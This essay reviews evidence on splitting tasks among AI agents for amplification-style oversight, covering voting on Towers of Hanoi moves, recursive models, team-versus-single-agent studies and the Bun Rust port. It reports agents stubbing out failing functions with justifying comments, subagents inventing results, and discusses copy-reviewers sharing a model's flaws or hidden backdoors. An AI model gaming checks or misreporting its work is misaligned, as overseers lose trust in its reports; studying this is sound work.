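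Later models are much better at individual steps. GPT-3 got about a third of its steps wrong even at depth 1, while by 2025 a small, cheap model made roughly one error in a thousand on the steps of a simple puzzle. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning without being shown how. Splitting a task among copies therefore faces a much harder comparison, because it has to beat a single model that already breaks the problem down within one text.

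### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models had solved the puzzle reliably only with up to five or six disks (63 moves for six).

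Each call to the model made one move. The model received the position of the disks, the previous move and a two-part strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returned its move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call.

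For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and every wrong vote goes to the same rival. With a required lead of k, the right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, a run that uses a single vote for each move is almost certain to contain an error. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves.

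The system also threw away responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long responses were usually a sign of muddled reasoning. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten. In one such response, the model tried to move a disk that had another on top of it, then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

The final run made no mistakes. It took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million calls, all to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues had estimated costs for several models and found that this one would be much cheaper than the more accurate o3-mini. They also calculated that asking for fewer moves per call saves money, because two answers count as matching votes only if all their moves match. By their formula, with 99.9% accuracy per move, asking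 for 10,000 moves per call would cost over 10,000 times as much as asking for one.

Votes were not perfectly independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting because many responses read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. The correct answer still won, but it would have lost if this misreading had been slightly more common.

Meyerson and colleagues say they supplied the strategy to test execution separately from insight, and they acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. In Ought's terms, the run is iteration rather than recursion. Recombining was trivial because the answer is just the moves in order. Handing over the work was also easy, because the position and the last move contain everything the next worker needs. The programmers in Ought's relays had no such summary and had to work out from their predecessors' notes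 what mattered.

*LEAD* (2026), a later study, added a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places on a line. It had the same limitation, because the prompt again included the best strategy.

Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety advantage in very small steps, since people can audit each one and the agents have less opportunity to work together on something harmful. This applies to the workers, but whoever writes the strategy could still direct them toward something harmful. An agent that sees only one move can't tell what the whole sequence is for, like the dog in Yudkowsky's Turing machine example.

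### When the model has to find the split

An appendix to the same paper reports a test without the supplied strategy, in which the model must multiply two numbers of five or six digits each. The model proposes several ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones, along with a rule for combining the answers, and further calls to the model vote on the proposals. The system then repeats this for each part, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This tests all three abilities, but many texts describe ways to divide a multiplication, so the model may have remembered one instead of discovering it.

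*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets models choose how to divide much longer inputs. A programming environment stores the input as a variable, which plays the same role as Ought's pointers. The model receives only the input's length, a short opening passage and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls copies of a model on the pieces. A short loop in the code can start thousands of these calls.

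In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The table gives scores out of 100. "Code only" means the model could handle the text with code but couldn't call other copies.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code only | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Questions that draw on several of 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
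| Classifying nearly every line and counting the results | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 76 |

In the first two rows, most of the improvement comes from keeping the text outside the model. The 1,000 documents were far too long for GPT-5 to read at once, so it scored zero alone. Calls to other copies helped most when almost every line mattered, because each copy could judge a few lines and a program could do the counting. Models that couldn't make these calls had to fall back on keyword searches. The meaning of one line hardly depends on the others, so these tasks avoid the difficulty Wu and colleagues had with novels.

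Splitting tasks helped a weaker model less. On the questions about code, Qwen3-Coder scored 66 without calling other copies of itself, 56 with one level of calls and 44 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes in the code the model wrote, which can recur at every level. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports unnecessary calls, broken formatting and runaway token use.

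An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to separating the ability to find a decomposition from the ability to execute it. They compared GPT-5.2 alone, the recursive system, and the recursive system with hints about how to divide the problems on LongCoT-mini, a set of difficult problems built from linked subproblems.

| Field | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, without hints | Recursive, with hints |
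|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did much worse than the plain model when it had to find its own way to split the problem, and somewhat better when it had hints. The model and its tools were the same in both cases, so much of the shortfall probably came from difficulty finding a good split. The large gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret because the system could also run code, and a program that searches through possibilities helps with both. The benchmark also guarantees that a good split exists, which nobody can assume for a question such as which transit design is better.

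Models seem to find good decompositions partly through practice. On the counting task, adding worked examples of decomposition to the prompt improved GPT-5's scores, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. Models often recovered from a bad first split, but those that started well did better overall. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of recursive problem-solving from other tasks, which raised its scores by a median of 28%.

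On less familiar problems, language models may lack the judgment to choose a good decomposition. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes how an AI agent and a human mathematician produced a computer-checked proof. The agent could prove precisely stated lemmas and split those that were too large, but the mathematician had to judge where to split them, which of several approaches the existing library of proofs could support, and when to abandon an approach. A poor split could produce pieces that were together harder to prove than the original. The paper presents this as an observation about one system at one time, and predicts that AI will improve quickly at such decisions.

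Recombining has had the least direct testing. EleutherAI used separate model calls for it but reported only the accuracy of the final answers. In most of the later experiments, recombining means listing moves, adding up counts or running code. H's job in the transit example is different because it requires value judgements that no program can supply.

### Several agents or one, with the same compute

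A system that makes many calls may do better because it does more computation. In Zhang and colleagues' counting task, one level of recursive calls raised GPT-5's score from 44 to 56, but it also raised the average cost per question from $0.14 to $0.43. For comparing pairs of lines, the cost rose from $0.16 to $0.33. These costs are of the same order, and the recursive system was slightly cheaper on the questions about code. Still, where the recursive system cost more, GPT-5 alone was not given extra attempts to match that cost.

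*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, instructions and total compute. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and types of team. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. In some teams, a central coordinator managed the other agents, which is the arrangement closest to amplification. In others, the agents talked as equals, or worked separately until the system pooled their results.

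| Task | Change in score compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, with agents talking as equals | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game, all types of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would take a score of 30% to about 54%. Financial analysis divides into parts that different agents can research at the same time, whereas in the planning task each decision limits the later ones. Dividing a fixed budget among agents also leaves each one with less for reasoning, and the agents use some of that budget to communicate. This overhead was a particular problem on tasks that require many tools.

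The type of team also affected errors. When agents worked separately, their mistakes reached the final result largely unchecked, and Kim and colleagues measured a 17.2-fold amplification of errors. A coordinator that checked the work reduced this to 4.4-fold. The scores combine the effects of finding a decomposition, executing the subtasks, recombining the results and communication overhead, so we can't tell from them which ability failed on the planning tasks.

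Each move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the one before, so the million-move run involved dependent steps just as the planning test did. The results probably differed because of what the agents had to work out and pass on. Meyerson and colleagues' agents already had a complete strategy and a complete description of the position. An agent planning in a less predictable game has to choose a strategy, and the next agent may need its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. A long sequence of steps is therefore not necessarily a barrier to decomposition if a short message can carry everything the next agent needs.

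*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. A single agent becomes less accurate as its context grows, while a team loses some accuracy each time one agent summarises its work for the next. Suppose a fresh agent makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps, each handoff adds a 1% chance of error, and a single agent's error rate gradually rises to 0.8% per step. Handing over after every step then adds more errors than it prevents, however long the task is. Handing over every ten steps adds only about 0.1% per step, so the team is more accurate on a long enough task. In one of the paper's own examples, a team that hands over after every second step always does better than a single agent on tasks of 28 steps or more, but a team that hands over after every step never does.

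The paper proves that splitting can never improve accuracy if an agent's error rate doesn't rise as its context grows. Better handling of long contexts would therefore weaken one of the main reasons for splitting. But the proof doesn't include voting, which made the million-move run possible. Voting on each step is much easier when the steps are short.

There is less evidence that splitting a task can save compute. In a preliminary observation on difficult competition mathematics, *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro often needed a limit of more than 20,000 tokens to reason through a problem directly, and sometimes still ran out. When the work was split, many problems took two to four steps of at most about 4,000 tokens each, or 8,000 to 16,000 in total. The paper notes that any saving depends on the number of steps, the tool overhead and when the system stops.

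IDA doesn't strictly need task splitting to outperform a single model at equal compute, because local help allows the copies of X to use more computation in total than one copy would. But if long reasoning by a single model, as in Ord's version of the loop, produces better answers for the same money, developers have little reason to divide tasks among a tree of copies, and overseers lose the small, separate steps that were supposed to be easier to check.

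Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. This threshold applies to a model's score on a particular task, and a better model can move on to harder tasks where it scores lower. The result suggests that amplification needs a supply of harder questions as X improves, but it doesn't show that the gains from amplification must eventually stop.

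### Which tasks divide well

*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that use more computation to answer a question, and groups them by how they divide the problem. Plans written by people suit work with a known procedure, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing a program. The model doesn't have to plan, and the plans can include checks for its known weaknesses, but they can't adapt to an unusual question. Models can write a plan for each question, but they sometimes leave out a necessary part or add irrelevant ones. If the steps are done in sequence, an early mistake can affect every later step. Parts done in parallel may give contradictory answers, and choosing the most common one assumes that the correct answer is the one reached most often.

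Kim and colleagues tried to predict which arrangement would suit a task from measurable features, including how decomposable the task is. Their formula chose the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how well any of them will do.

The choice of test tasks makes decomposition look easier than it may be in general. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) has an unusually careful design. It varies only how much of the work each agent does, and includes comparisons with a single agent and with matched token use. But it tests agents on determining the sales tax on a cross-border transaction because that task has clear answers and a fixed sequence of decisions: the type of product, the jurisdiction, the rate, any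 exemption and who has to pay. This lets the researchers score each decision separately, but it also means they already know the decomposition.

Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into steps a model can handle, or have divisions that would take an impractical amount of computation to discover. They point out that every calculation a model makes already breaks down into simple operations on a chip, and they hope that some useful division into steps expressed in language lies between that level and the whole problem. As with the complexity proofs, knowing that the chip-level division exists doesn't help anyone find the one in language.

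### Splitting a judgement between people and a model

In all these experiments, researchers knew the right answers, but overseers of an advanced AI often won't know them, so splitting a question needs to help them notice when the AI is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They used questions that had reliable answers but that both people and models often got wrong, including whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive.

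In one condition, Gemini divided each question into subtasks and suggested answers where it was confident. A person could change these answers and had to complete the remaining subtasks. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for the person to review. This partly reverses the roles of H and X in IDA. The researchers used the most common answer among three people.

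| Questions | People without help | People with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,957 questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong on its own | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People did slightly better overall. They improved on questions that Gemini could already answer but corrected far fewer of its mistakes, which is where oversight matters most. One likely reason is that Gemini left them little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, it had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

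The comparison doesn't prove the subtasks caused the change, because the researchers treat differences between conditions as observational. People might also do better if they chose the subquestions, or answered them before seeing the model's suggestions. Shi and colleagues say it is an open challenge to combine human and AI judgement so that the result beats either alone. Their study found large gains on some tasks, including over 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness. But when people judged detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 84.9% with subtasks.

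## Teams of AI agents on real projects

Companies now use teams of AI agents for work that customers depend on. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, and the members of a team are usually copies of one model or of closely related models. Copies of one model have the same weights, and developers can give every member the same goal and instructions, much as HCH's defenders supposed. But these projects are not controlled experiments. Few accounts compare the team with a single agent, and most come from companies that sell the models and choose which projects to describe.

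### Searching in parallel

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent writes a plan, sends separate questions to several subagents, reads their findings and decides whether to start more subagents. On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the job among subagents, but the single agent searched step by step and failed.

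The team also used many more tokens. A single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a team uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. This finding supports local help, which allows a group to do more computation than one member, but it doesn't show that dividing the work makes each token more useful.

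Early versions delegated badly. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent also started 50 subagents for some simple questions. The developers added rules for how many subagents to use, and told the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries. The developers therefore supplied part of the skill needed to decompose a question.

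Another model graded the answers, and this grading worked best when a question had a clear answer. Human testers noticed that the agents tended to choose pages designed to rank highly in search engines over academic papers, a bias the automatic tests had missed.

### Half a million lines of Zig

In 2025, Anthropic thought most programming was a poor fit for teams of agents because it has too few parts that agents can work on independently. A year later, Sumner, an Anthropic engineer, used a team of agents to rewrite Bun, a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code. He had created Bun, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The work took him 11 days, with about 50 automated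 workflows and, for much of it, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

He split the work as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needs each piece of stored data, and saved the answers in a shared table.
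2. The agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.
3. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow shared out among the 64 agents.
4. Agents fixed crashes and failing tests until Bun passed its whole test suite on all six platforms.

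Each translator had the old Zig file as a complete specification, and the guide had already settled the choices that affected many files. Bun's test suite, which contains about a million assertions, made the result checkable. Bun's programmers had written the suite in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test both versions.

The reviewing agents caught other mistakes before any test ran. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible but released a block of memory that another library was still using. The reviewer saw only the changed lines, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the changes were wrong.

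In a guide to large code migrations, Anthropic (2026) puts the cost at around $165,000 and reports 19 regressions (features that had stopped working) that surfaced after the entire test suite had passed. The team has since fixed them. The developer Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version is in real use by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

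Liu (2026) objected on a personal blog that no human had read the whole codebase, and that tests check only known behaviour on known paths. Tests can miss faults in error handling, or in what happens when several processes change the same data. The 19 regressions support this objection. They are few for about a million lines of code, but they include only the faults that somebody has noticed.

Mike Krieger, another Anthropic employee, had no comparable test suite when he used hundreds of agents to move a tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared the results. Krieger ran the whole migration three times, revising the rules between runs and throwing away the first two results. Claude also designed a broader set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, which exposed small faults that the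 seven tasks had missed.

Anthropic explains that code migrations suit teams of agents well because the agents can work on thousands of files at once, the old code defines what the new code must do, and each failed test identifies the next task. Few other projects are like this. A new transit plan, for example, has no earlier version to match.

### What the copies gained from being copies

HCH's defenders expected copies to benefit from a shared protocol, and the Bun port shows this benefit. Sumner could correct the agents by changing their instructions, whereas a company would have had to retrain 64 people. About two minutes into the main translation, agents working in the same folders began running commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude add a ban on those commands to the instructions, and the work resumed. Later, when he asked for code that compiled,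 agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

Shared goals helped less, since the agents that erased each other's work had no conflict of interest. This fits Wentworth's view that well-meaning workers still get in each other's way. Sumner also had different agents write and review the code because he expected an agent to favour its own code, as a human programmer might.

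Copies of an AI agent start out identical, but once they have read different material, they have to explain things to each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of cooperative games in which agents did well when they clearly had the same information, but struggled as the games depended more on working out what the others knew. It also cites evidence that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view when agents debate.

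These teams can tolerate some waste, as HCH could. In each of Bun's loops, three of the four agents reviewed or corrected the fourth's work, and the port used 690 million output tokens, or roughly 690 per line of new code.

But no team came close to HCH's size. Sumner ran 64 agents on one machine, which didn't have enough disk space to give each its own copy of the project, and a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. The teams were also shallow. Anthropic's research system has a lead agent and one layer of subagents, so it can't show what happens to an answer after ten levels of delegation.

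Each agent can also take in far more text than a worker in HCH. The lead agent in the research system can hold 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 3,750 words in 15 minutes, about a fortieth as much. The success of these agents is therefore little evidence that work can be split into much smaller pieces.

### Conflicting assumptions

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argued against such teams the day before Anthropic published its account. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. His example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Showing both subagents the full request would help, but they might still choose clashing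 visual styles, because every action involves unstated decisions.

Yan recommended using a single agent that works continuously, with another model to summarise its history if the history gets too long. Yan's example is hypothetical, but Anthropic's three subagents had a similar problem when they were given vague instructions. The Bun port mostly avoided this problem because its guide stated the important decisions before the agents started writing.

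About ten months later, Cognition announced that circumstances had changed and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. According to eChai Ventures' *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?* (2026), the company now advises that extra agents can research or review as long as only one agent writes. Sumner broke this rule with 64 agents, but translating a file leaves agents far fewer decisions to make than designing a game.

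Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures more systematically in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using 1,642 records of agent teams at work from seven popular software frameworks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They compare these failures with those in human organisations, where a bad structure can make capable people fail.

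The study used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so its failure rates are out of date, but the types of failure may have persisted. *DCFA* (2026), a paper on tracing such failures to their causes, still describes brittle coordination and cascading errors in long tasks, although it relies partly on the same study. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that several causes can interact in one failure. This makes it hard to tell from records of failures whether a single agent would have succeeded.

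### Two rejected research papers

Open-ended research has no test suite to check its quality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, a lead agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and a separate budget for experiments, and it could start subagents. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

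The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Delegation worked reasonably well. The researchers found five cases in which subagents had invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, had caught all five.

The agents had more trouble deciding what to do next. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In one run, the lead agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never resumed the search. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the method it was looking for could not exist.

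A separate reviewing agent saw only the finished draft. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But it mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints, and the lead agent responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything, because neither paper was good. The lead agent could also give the question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it rarely did.

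Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a mode that also coordinates several agents, and saw nearly all the same problems. But the study covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Nobody gave the questions to an agent without subagents, so the poor judgement may come from the model rather than from dividing the work.

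### One agent working for longer

Even the successful projects may owe more to better models than to teamwork. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

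Sixteen hours is about 274 periods of 3.5 minutes, so if decomposition were easy, developers might have handled tasks that long by dividing them among hundreds of copies of GPT-4. Instead, they trained models that can do the whole task. Anthropic likewise found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved material often matched or beat teams, at much lower cost.

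This doesn't refute decomposability, because a single agent also breaks up a long task by writing out steps, running tests and keeping notes. If its text outgrows the context window, it continues from a summary, much like the next player in Ought's relay. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a software fault forced the lead agent to start again from its project files 14 times on one question and five times on the other. The researchers saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure. The evidence is weak, since there were two papers and both were poor, but an agent can apparently resume days of work from files it wrote itself. The programmers in Ought's relay often could not do this with other people's notes.

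Teams have done best at increasing capability on wide tasks, which have many parts, each of which one agent can finish alone. Each new model can handle larger parts, so there is less reason to divide a given task. Teams remain useful when the material does not fit in one context window or when speed matters, but neither advantage requires the deep trees that HCH relies on.

### Who checks the checkers

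Dividing the work may still be valuable for oversight, because nobody can easily inspect many hours of a single agent's work. In the Bun port, it gave each reviewer a small change to judge. Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and looked for repeated mistakes. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had caused it instead of correcting the code by hand, so he could supervise far more code than he could read.

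But the compiler and the test suite provided the final check, and IDA is meant for tasks without such outside checks. A reviewer can tell whether a transit timetable follows planning rules, but not whether those rules produce a good transit system. The reviewing agents in the research experiments had to answer a question more like the second one, and they mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts considered clearly unacceptable.

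The Bun reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code, so they could share its flaws. If the model had learned to plant backdoors and ignore them in review, two reviewers would have offered little more protection than one, and a test suite for Bun's normal behaviour would probably have missed the backdoors too.
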